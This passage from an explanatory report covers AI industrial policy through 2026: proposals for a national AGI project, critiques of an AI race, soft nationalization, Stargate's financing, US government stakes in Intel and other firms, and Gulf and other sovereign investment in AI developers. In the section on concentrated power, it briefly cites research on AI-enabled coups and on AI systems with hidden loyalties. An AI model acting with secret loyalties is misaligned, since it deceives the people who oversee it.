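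The companies might join the predicted project through a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, rather than through an ordinary nationalization, and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. They would join "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner proposed offering other countries some of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, but did not propose giving the American public a share of the companies' profits.

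Aschenbrenner had little faith in the government's competence. It had also been slow to support nuclear research, giving the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 at first. But he argued that leaving superintelligence to private companies would be worse.

A congressional advisory body made a similar recommendation that November. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted AI supplies to have a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defense procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, approved the report.

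Martina and Tong (2024) noted in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the commission gave no investment strategy. Commissioner Michael Kuiken later told Axios (2025) that the government would work through contracts with industry, as it had for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. The recommendation would therefore make the government a very large customer of AI companies without giving it an ownership stake in them.

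Money is a weaker reason for a state project than it was in the 1940s. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output at their peaks, equivalent to roughly $100 billion a year now. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, found that this about equals the yearly investment promised for Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. Anthropic raised nearly as much in its November 2026 share sale. Companies that can raise this much privately need other things from the state, including protection from spies.

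The case for protecting the labs from espionage is stronger, but it does not require merging them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on a year of research, asserted that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. It also warned that a national project would be hard to secure. The government could impose the same security rules on separate companies, and a merger would put all their secrets in one place.

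### Racing, secrecy and concentrated power

Critics of the commission questioned whether China was racing to build AGI. On the day the report appeared, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commission had called for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". Kuiken answered in the interview with Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that it had fallen behind. That rule is reasonable for defensive preparations, but it is a much weaker reason to start a race, because no evidence about what China is doing could count against it.

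Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the reasons given for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. A race would also leave less time to make the system controllable, and the winning government might become too powerful for its own citizens to restrain. Katzke and Futerman therefore favored cooperation with China. They believed each side would prefer mutual restraint to a race if it could trust the other, so ways to verify an agreement would be especially valuable.

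Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reached a similar conclusion about a Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), although they wanted the United States to compete in other ways. They expected China to notice a giant computing site in the desert and sabotage it, first by cyberattack and if necessary by force. Their argument is persuasive only if China believes that superintelligence is close and that the project could produce it, but Aschenbrenner's forecast requires officials in Washington to believe much the same.

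Secrecy creates a different problem at home. Neither Congress as a whole nor the vice president knew about the original Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner recognized the danger and suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. More generally, he trusted the courts, the Constitution and military officers' willingness to refuse illegal orders, which have long restrained American governments.

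Those restraints depend on people, many of whom AI could replace. Aschenbrenner warned that a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help once AI had automated their jobs. The same reasoning applies to a president whose government needs fewer soldiers and officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, developed this argument and identified three main dangers: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A secret national project would make exclusive access more likely. The paper recommended giving several independent institutions access to advanced AI and auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties.

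Even if the companies stayed separate, one of them could pull ahead and misuse its lead. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought found the effects of a merger on racing and security unclear, but thought a merger would probably concentrate power further. The risk of concentrated power seems the strongest objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, because it remains even if the project is competent and wins the race.

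By 2026 the think tank RAND had compared seven strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China and a verified global halt, without choosing one. Its paper, which Jack Clark summarized in *Import AI 473*, recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open. The right choice depends on facts nobody yet knows, such as whether one country can gain a decisive lead and whether rivals can verify an agreement to stop. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought actual US policy looked more like simple acceleration.

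### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke thought a single government project was unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons, as they wrote in *Soft Nationalization* (August 2024), published by the research group Convergence Analysis. AI already had enormous private investment and customers throughout the economy, whereas nuclear research in the 1940s had no large private industry around it.

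Cheng and Katzke expected the government to tighten its control over the companies in steps as its worries about national security grew. It could combine contracts, security requirements, export controls and limits on what the companies may release as needed, and would fully nationalize them only as a last resort. The companies would remain private, but it would become harder to tell whether the government was regulating them or running them.

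The government could therefore gain much of the control that Aschenbrenner predicted without Congress voting to create a national project. The gradual approach is politically attractive because each step is small, but it also makes accountability harder. A national project would at least have a budget and a director whom Congress could question, while informal pressure on a company may leave no public record.

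Events up to December 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's forecast better than Aschenbrenner's, although Aschenbrenner's deadline is still two years away. The leading developers have not merged, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public, which would make a quiet merger harder. The White House has become involved in deciding when OpenAI can release its strongest models. The government can also gain influence by holding shares in a company, as it does at Intel, without taking it over.

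## The United States as builder and shareholder, 2025

In 2025 the US government began helping AI companies build data centers, mainly with land, permits and support for power plants. In separate deals, it also became a shareholder in chipmakers and mining companies. When it paid companies directly, it increasingly wanted shares in return.

### Stargate and who pays for it

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture, at the White House. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank joined him. The partners promised to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion. The government put in no money, though the setting made Stargate look like a federal program. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help the companies build power plants.

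Stargate's first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, a fund from Abu Dhabi. Elon Musk objected within hours that they didn't have the money, which Altman denied. Much of the money has since come from lenders and other companies. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and its partners borrowed to put up the buildings. Oracle rents them and supplies the computers, and OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power. OpenAI spends more than it earns, so it depends on new investment to keep paying. Stargate's investors and lenders are therefore counting on OpenAI's customers to eventually cover the cost. Local taxpayers also contribute through tax breaks.

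### Land, permits and power

A week before Stargate was announced, President Biden had ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centers, on the condition that developers paid the full cost and supplied enough clean power. The Trump administration kept the plan to use federal land but dropped the clean power requirement. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 contained more than 90 recommendations, including lighter environmental reviews for data centers and a larger electricity grid.

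Trump signed an order the same day to speed up permits for large projects, such as those needing more than 100 megawatts of new power. He also told the Commerce Department to start offering financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for data centers that private developers would pay to build.

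Faster approval can be worth a lot to a company even when it costs the government little. If a developer has borrowed $10 billion at 8 percent to buy chips, a year's wait for electricity costs $800 million in interest while the chips lose value. Federal agencies can remove only some of the delay, because most data centers are on private land and need approval from local governments and utilities.

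The government has put more of its own money into electricity. In October 2025 it agreed to arrange financing and permits for at least $80 billion of nuclear reactors built by Westinghouse. In return it can receive 20 percent of the cash that Westinghouse pays its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion. A month later the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's power.

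Rising electricity bills then made data centers politically awkward. In March 2026 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House pledge to pay for the new power their data centers need. The pledge does not bind the state regulators who decide how utilities divide costs among customers. By the end of 2026 politicians and companies were also discussing a data-center dividend for the public.

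### The tax credit and the backstop

In a letter to the White House on 27 October 2025, OpenAI asked the administration to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. If the whole cost of a $50 billion data center qualified, the credit would be worth $17.5 billion, and taxpayers would bear that cost without owning any of the building. OpenAI also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of equipment that was in short supply.

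On 5 November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company was looking for banks, private investors and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She described a federal "backstop" that would guarantee the debt. A guarantee lets a company borrow more against the same chips and pay less interest, because taxpayers take on part of the lender's risk. On $10 billion of debt, cutting the interest rate from 9 percent to 6 percent would save $300 million a year.

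Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. He added that he did not think anyone was really asking for a bailout, and that the administration still wanted to make permitting and power generation easier.

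Altman also denied wanting government guarantees for OpenAI's data centers. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions. He suggested that the government could build and own data centers, provided it received the profits. At the time, he put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and its yearly revenue at roughly $20 billion. OpenAI later lowered its spending plans.

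Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter, in which OpenAI requested guarantees for manufacturers and a tax credit for data centers, but not with what Friar first said about chips. Most likely, OpenAI wanted a large subsidy and Friar also briefly suggested a guarantee, an idea the company dropped once it drew attention.

Sacks's argument covers the failure of one developer, but it is less convincing for a general fall in AI investment, which could hit all five companies and their lenders at once. In 2008 the government rescued financial companies it had promised nothing beforehand, because it feared their collapse would harm everyone else. Lenders who expect a similar rescue might already be charging AI companies less interest.

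### A sovereign wealth fund without a fund

On 3 February 2025 Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to plan a US sovereign wealth fund. They had 90 days to propose how to finance and govern it, and to decide whether it needed a new law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to have the fund running within a year.

The US sovereign wealth fund was still only a proposal in mid-2026, according to *Wind of change* in the newsletter betterthanrandom. Officials had reportedly presented plans, but Trump did not approve them. Funding was an obvious difficulty because the US government, unlike Norway's, has no surplus to invest and borrows well over $1 trillion a year.

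The administration began acquiring shares anyway, through several departments. Rebecca Patterson of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign policy think tank, noted in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (CFR, 2026) that no single body manages them. The government therefore has holdings comparable to those of a small sovereign wealth fund, but lacks the common investment policy and independent managers that Norway's fund has.

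### The Intel deal, step by step

Intel was the main American company still trying to make the most advanced chips, but it had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 and another $3.7 billion in the first half of 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. The government had awarded it about $11 billion under the CHIPS Act and a related military program called Secure Enclave, but had paid only $2.2 billion of this. The rest depended on Intel meeting its commitments, and the company was already delaying a factory in Ohio.

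In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met him at the White House on 11 August, and eleven days later they agreed that the government would release the remaining $8.9 billion and receive 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each. The money included $5.7 billion from the CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program.

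The shares were trading at about $24.80, so the government's stake was worth $10.7 billion, $1.9 billion more than it paid. Trump said the United States had paid nothing for the stake. That is roughly true if Intel would have received the grants anyway. But the government also gave up rights that protected taxpayers. Intel announced that the government would drop its claims to recover the $2.2 billion already paid or to share in profits from it. The Commerce Department also released Intel from most of its remaining obligations under the CHIPS grant. If Intel would otherwise have missed its targets and lost some of the money, the deal cost taxpayers that amount.

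The government was to receive its Intel shares in stages. When the deal closed on 27 August, Intel received $5.695 billion and issued 274.6 million shares to the government. It put the other 158.7 million in escrow, to be released as the government paid out the Secure Enclave money (Intel, 2025).

Intel described the stake as 9.9 percent of the company, apparently by dividing the new shares by the number that existed before the deal. Intel also gave the government a warrant on 240.5 million shares, which it described as another 5 percent. That implies about 4.81 billion shares after the deal, so the government's 433.3 million shares would be 9.0 percent. Intel has since sold 214.8 million shares to Nvidia and, in August 2026, agreed to sell another 210.5 million. Those two sales alone would reduce the government's share to about 8.3 percent.

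The Intel contract gives the government little control over the company, although Trump announced that the country "now fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL" (Price and Liedtke, 2025). The government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. The stake is therefore passive, but its votes help the board against shareholders who oppose it. Norway's fund, by contrast, can vote against a company's managers, as it did over Musk's pay at Tesla.

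The warrant gives the government more influence because it works mainly as a penalty for selling Intel's foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. It lets the government buy the extra shares at $20 each within five years, but only if Intel's stake in the foundry falls below 51 percent. At the early December 2026 price of about $60, using the warrant would give the government roughly $9.5 billion at other shareholders' expense, and that amount grows as Intel's share price rises.

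### Was it legal, and was it voluntary?

Congress never clearly authorized the government's purchase of Intel shares. The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department give chipmakers "financial assistance" on terms it considers appropriate, but does not mention taking shares. Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2022 to require the government to take equity or warrants from the companies it subsidized, but the Senate did not adopt their amendment. In *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, the lawyer Peter Harrell (2025) concluded that the deal probably complied with the letter of the law. He thought it violated the spirit, because Congress had meant the money to pay for factories and the government had loosened Intel's duty to build them.

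Harrell also pointed out that a company that agrees to such a deal is unlikely to challenge it in court. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has challenged Intel's deal by suing the Commerce Department and the company's directors, who he says gave in to "extortion". The case reached federal court in April 2026, and in May Intel and the department asked the judge to dismiss it. A hearing is due on 10 December.

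Documents from the lawsuit show that the government pressed Intel hard to accept the deal. According to Intel's notes of a call in August 2025, a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said this would have consequences he could not predict, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

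Both accounts could be partly true. Intel gained cash and freedom from its obligations, but it also had reason to fear a government that had just demanded its chief executive's resignation. The same doubt would apply to any AI company that gave shares to a government while that government was deciding on the company's permits, contracts or product releases.

### From one stake to about thirty

The Intel deal was the administration's largest but not its first. The others differ in what the government gave and how much influence it gained.

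| Company | What the government gave | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| US Steel, June 2025 | Permission for Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company | A golden share, with a say over moving the company abroad, cutting planned investment or relocating jobs, but no claim on profits |
| MP Materials, a rare-earth miner, July 2025 | $400 million for preferred shares, a guaranteed minimum price and a promise to buy magnets | Shares and warrants for about 15 percent of the company |
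| Lithium Americas, autumn 2025 | Easier terms on a federal loan of about $2.3 billion | Warrants for 5 percent of the company and 5 percent of its Nevada mining venture |
| USA Rare Earth, January 2026 | A package of about $1.6 billion, mostly loans | A stake of about 10 percent |
| Nine quantum-computing companies, May 2026 | $2.0 billion in planned CHIPS Act funding, half of it for IBM | A minority, non-controlling stake in each |

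The golden share at US Steel has no financial value to taxpayers, but it has given the government the most direct control over a company's operations. The administration used it in 2025 to stop US Steel from ending production at an Illinois plant. The government holds Intel shares worth billions of dollars but has no comparable right at that company.

The legal grounds also vary. The golden share came out of a national security review of a foreign takeover, in which the president can block the sale if the companies refuse his terms. For MP Materials, the government probably relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it support industries needed for defense. Harrell found that neither the law governing such reviews nor the Defense Production Act mentions equity stakes, though both are broad enough to permit them if the company consents. He thought regular demands for shares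 in return for permits or contracts would eventually lead to a lawsuit.

Counts of the government's stakes vary by source and by what they include. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the policy, counted direct shareholdings in 12 companies in February 2026 (Lincicome, 2026, *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*). By June it estimated roughly 20 companies, including those in which the government held only warrants or a golden share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In August it counted 31 deals. CFR's *Washington's Growing Portfolio* gave a similar total of 29 deals worth $26.5 billion, of which Intel's $8.9 billion would be about a third. Some of these deals were still only letters of intent, as the quantum awards were when NIST announced them in *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* (2026).

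Congress has been slow to set rules. A defense bill pending in August 2026 would have explicitly authorized the Pentagon to take ownership stakes for the first time, with some limits. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute wanted Congress to set deadlines for selling the shares instead.

### What the Intel gain shows

The value of the government's Intel shares has risen and fallen sharply.

| Date | Share price | Value of 433.3 million shares |
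|---|---|---|
| Price the government paid, August 2025 | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| Record close, 22 June 2026 | $140.94 | $61.1 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion |
| 2 December 2026 | $59.68 | $25.9 billion |

In July 2026 Trump said he thought the government had made "60 or $70 billion in eight months" (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). The gain on its Intel shares was about $52 billion even at the record close, and by early December it had shrunk to $17 billion. That was still an excellent return, with the shares worth 2.9 times what the government had paid, although it had not sold any.

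Intel's data center and AI revenue rose 78 percent in a year, to $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Moadel (2026), in *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High*. Annual sales in its custom chip business grew from $200 million when Tan took over to more than $5 billion. Demand for AI servers and Tan's management could explain much of this growth without the government's stake. The money from the deal is also a poor explanation, because the government had already awarded Intel the grants, although the deal delivered the cash sooner and with fewer conditions.

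Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel at $23.28 a share a few weeks after the government's deal, and by December 2026 those shares were worth 2.6 times what it had paid. The government's return was higher entirely because it bought at a lower price. Anyone who bought Intel shares in late summer 2025 would have made a similar gain, so the government's return is not evidence that it chose or managed its investment unusually well.

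The comparison cannot rule out that the government's involvement raised the price for every shareholder. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, argued that it did. Cato calculated that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less in August 2026 if its shares had only kept pace with the rest of the chip industry, and Lincicome attributed a good part of the difference to investors betting on political favor. The calculation can't separate that effect from the effect of Tan's turnaround, which Lincicome acknowledged had achieved something.

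There is evidence that the White House helped Intel find customers. Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly pressed Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to use Intel's factories while Cook was seeking an exemption from tariffs. Apple got the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel. The announcement added tens of billions of dollars to Intel's value in one day, although the companies had not confirmed the deal by August. Nvidia and SpaceX reportedly came under similar pressure to work with Intel.

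If the government raises the value of its shares by pushing other companies to buy from Intel, some of the gain comes at the expense of those companies, which may pay more or accept worse chips. Taxpayers would also lose the tariff revenue that Apple no longer owed. The rise in Intel's share price reflects neither these losses nor any benefit to national security from having an American maker of advanced chips. That benefit was the government's main reason for the deal and would be worth paying for even if the shares had fallen.

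Intel is also the most successful of about thirty deals. Lincicome found that the others together had returned little by August 2026, and that several of the stocks were trading below the price the government paid. He doubted that the government could ever collect its profit on Intel, because private investors would sell as soon as it did. That doubt goes too far, since the Treasury sold its shares in Citigroup and AIG gradually and at a profit after the 2008 crisis.

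A stake in a leading AI developer would start from a much higher valuation than the Intel stake did. When the government bought into Intel, the company was worth about $100 billion and investors doubted that its factories had a future. OpenAI's latest valuation is $1.25 trillion, so a buyer at that price would need the company to reach about $3.6 trillion to match the return on Intel. The public would gain from donated shares at any valuation, but Intel's recovery is no guide to how much those shares would later be worth.

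The Intel stake has also produced no income to share out, because the company suspended its dividend in 2024. Selling 5 percent of the stake would have raised $3.1 billion at the June 2026 peak, or about $9 per US resident, and $1.3 billion in early December, or about $4 per resident.

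## Other governments as investors in AI developers, 2024 to 2026

While the US government was acquiring shares in chipmakers and mines, other governments bought shares in American AI developers. By December 2026, funds backed by Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore had invested in Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi also owned part of OpenAI. The funds bought in alongside private investors, so they didn't need a new law or a gift of shares from the companies. Britain, France, South Korea and China mostly invested at home, for different reasons.

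### Sovereign funds in Anthropic and OpenAI

Abu Dhabi invests in AI mainly through MGX, a company it set up in 2024 with the state fund Mubadala and the AI group G42. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the emirate's deputy ruler and the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. MGX's $49 billion fund includes money from outside investors, and Dina (2026) reported in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that it was the first fund for which the emirate turned to them.

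MGX joined an OpenAI funding round in October 2024, according to Arabian Business' *Abu Dhabi’s MGX participates in OpenAI’s record $6.6 billion fundraise*. It made its fifth follow-on investment in the company in the March 2026 round, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026).

Abu Dhabi acquired its first stake in Anthropic through the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested early in the company. In March 2024, a Mubadala subsidiary agreed to buy about $500 million of FTX's Anthropic shares. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which manages more than $580 billion, invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and again in the next two funding rounds, as Darasha reported for the news site Zawya. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, helped lead both of those later rounds, and Temasek, Singapore's other large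 state investor, joined the second.

| Date | Company and sale | Total raised | Valuation | State-backed buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | MGX |
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | MGX |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA, GIC |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, shares sold by employees | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | MGX |
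| February 2026 | Anthropic, Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, MGX, QIA |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | MGX |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | GIC, MGX, QIA, Temasek |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, IPO | $93.5 billion | $1.5 trillion | MGX |

The totals cover all investors, and the state funds' own contributions are mostly undisclosed. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson put the fund's unrealized gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion at the end of the first day of trading. The stake must be worth more than the gain, so at that day's price of $97.17 MGX owned at least 206 million shares, or about 1.1 percent of the fully diluted company.

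The sovereign funds did well largely because they bought early. An Anthropic share bought in the February 2026 round was worth more than three times as much at the IPO price nine months later, even after allowing for new shares issued in between. An American public fund that bought now would pay the higher price. The foreign funds also took a risk that such comparisons leave out, since nobody knew in 2024 that Anthropic would be worth more than $1 trillion two years later.

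GIC explained its investment much as a private fund would. Its head of private equity called Anthropic "the clear category leader in enterprise AI" when GIC announced the February round. GIC plans to keep its shares now that the company is public, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026). MGX has invested in three competing developers, including xAI, now part of SpaceX, so it benefits if any of them pulls ahead.

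### How much say the shares give

The foreign funds have very little formal power at either company. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, regardless of who owns the shares. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders can outvote all other shareholders on the remaining three (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Even if every sovereign fund held Class A shares and voted the same way, they could not elect one director without the founders. If they hold Class N shares, they cannot vote for directors.

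Federal law also encourages foreign governments to stay passive investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of government agencies, can review even a small foreign stake in a sensitive technology company if the stake gives the investor a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. The committee has much less power over a small stake with none of these rights.

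An investor without votes can still have influence if the company needs more of its money. OpenAI is more exposed to this influence than Anthropic. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion from a group of UAE funds. OpenAI had set the price itself, without the lead investor who would normally negotiate it, and later lowered it. By November the UAE group was expected to be the round's largest investor, with a commitment of several billion dollars, while SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions, according to TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*. Abu Dhabi is both an investor in OpenAI and the site of a large data center project that G42 is building with OpenAI as a partner.

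### Anthropic's case for Gulf money

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had long argued that democracies should lead in AI, and the company had refused Saudi money when FTX was selling its Anthropic shares. In July 2025 Amodei told employees, in a message obtained by WIRED, that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators", which he called a "real downside", but thought it hard to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

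Amodei's main reason for being open to Gulf investment was the cost of staying at the frontier. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with its rivals without some of it. He still opposed data centers in the Gulf because they would give authoritarian governments physical possession of powerful hardware. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Anthropic would accept only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial" investment.

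Amodei also acknowledged that, under this plan, investors who might contribute to the next round could gain "soft power", which would make their other requests harder to refuse. He proposed taking what money the company could get without conditions and refusing if investors asked for more.

Critics thought the company had abandoned its principles. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the decision as a sign that even developers with an ethical reputation give way when they need enough money. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) returned to the subject after Anthropic urged the United States and its allies, in a May 2026 policy paper, to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, especially China's. Anthropic did not mention in the policy paper that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owned part of the company.

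The charge of inconsistency is fair if Anthropic objects to authoritarian governments profiting from AI, but weaker if it objects to their controlling it, because a stake of around 1 percent with few or no votes gives Abu Dhabi neither the models nor the computers. The IPO has probably also reduced the danger of soft power, since Anthropic can now raise money from anyone who buys listed shares, and the $91.6 billion it received makes any single investor easier to refuse. But Gulf governments had already profited from the company's success, as Amodei expected.

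### Britain's Sovereign AI Unit

Britain has no independent AI developer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic, and its best-known AI company, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. In April 2026 the government launched the Sovereign AI Unit, with £500 million to help British start-ups grow without leaving the country. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes the aim as making Britain "an AI maker, not just an AI taker".

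The unit buys shares like a venture capital fund. Its first investment was in Callosum, a London company whose software lets different kinds of chips work together. It also gave six other start-ups time on public supercomputers, and some of them granted it a right of first refusal on future investments. This right gives the state a chance to invest before others do, but no shares until it buys them.

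Each start-up can receive up to 1 million hours of computing time on an AI chip. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, that is worth up to $3 million, which is substantial for a small company but a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed. The unit's entire £500 million (about $650 million) would have bought about 0.04 percent of Anthropic at its IPO.

The investments grew during the year. The UK Sovereign AI Fund says it normally invests £1 million to £10 million in a company. In November, it and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile, which designs AI chips in Bristol and London (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* cites a newspaper report that the fund contributed hundreds of millions of pounds to a round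 of about $700 million, which valued Fractile at $6.5 billion. If so, one company received at least two-fifths of the amount originally announced for the whole unit. The government may have found more money, since it published a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan in the autumn.

Later in November the fund invested in Agon, a maker of autonomous defense systems, together with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, but the government did not disclose its share (Wraight, 2026, *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*), so the public cannot tell how much of the company it owns. The other investments are too recent to show a meaningful gain or loss.

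Britain's dealings with the American developers are separate from the fund and involve no shares. Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Both cover the use of AI in public services and cooperation with the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The OpenAI memorandum also discusses investment in British data centers. Neither is legally binding. The memorandums give the government better access to the companies and their technology, but they give British taxpayers no claim on the profits.

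### France and South Korea

France has a substantial AI developer, Mistral, and the state owns a small part of it through Bpifrance, the public investment bank. Bpifrance and other existing investors put more money into Mistral in September 2025, in a €1.7 billion round that valued the company at €11.7 billion. Most of the money came from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment.

Bpifrance and Mistral have also joined MGX in a venture called Campus AI, which plans up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France. Mistral will have priority access, according to Varghese. The project is meant to make France less dependent on foreign computing, but it relies partly on money from Abu Dhabi. Public money for European data centers has been slow to arrive. The European Union invited bids in July 2026 for seven very large AI computing centers, with a headline figure of €30 billion, but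 Stanciuc found that governments had committed only about €1 billion of it.

South Korea's much larger National Growth Fund, launched in December 2025, is meant to provide 150 trillion won (roughly $100 billion) over five years for AI, chips and other strategic industries. Half is to come from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors. Much of the money will go to loans and infrastructure, so the state will invest far less than the total in company shares.

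In March 2025, three months before he was elected president of South Korea, Lee Jae-myung suggested something closer to a citizen dividend. He imagined a Korean company as successful as Nvidia, with 30 percent of its shares belonging to the whole population, and thought the income might make the country less dependent on taxes. Opponents accused him of wanting to seize private companies. The growth fund is more modest. Ordinary savers can buy a portion of it, and public money absorbs the first losses. Only people with savings to invest can benefit from this, whereas Lee's idea would have covered everyone.

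### China's 1 percent shares

A government can gain more control from a 1 percent stake in a company than Abu Dhabi has gained from the billions it has invested. In April 2021 a state-owned company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary for about 2 million yuan, or $300,000, and received the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A fund set up by China's internet regulator owned part of the buyer. ByteDance owns the video app Douyin and has since become one of China's leading AI developers.

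Chinese officials call these holdings "special management shares". The state pays very little for them because it is buying them mainly for the board seat, not the profits. TikTok, which ByteDance also owned, told US senators in 2022 that the subsidiary had needed the arrangement to get a news license for its Chinese apps, and that the state's stake had no effect on business outside China. State-backed funds later bought similar stakes in parts of Alibaba. The shares resemble the US government's golden share in US Steel, which also lets the government appoint a director.

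It is unclear how much the shares add to the power of the Chinese government, which can already license, fine or close technology companies. But a director learns about plans earlier than a regulator would and can object before the company acts. The arrangement was designed for news and video, so it is weak evidence of how the government directs the training of AI models.

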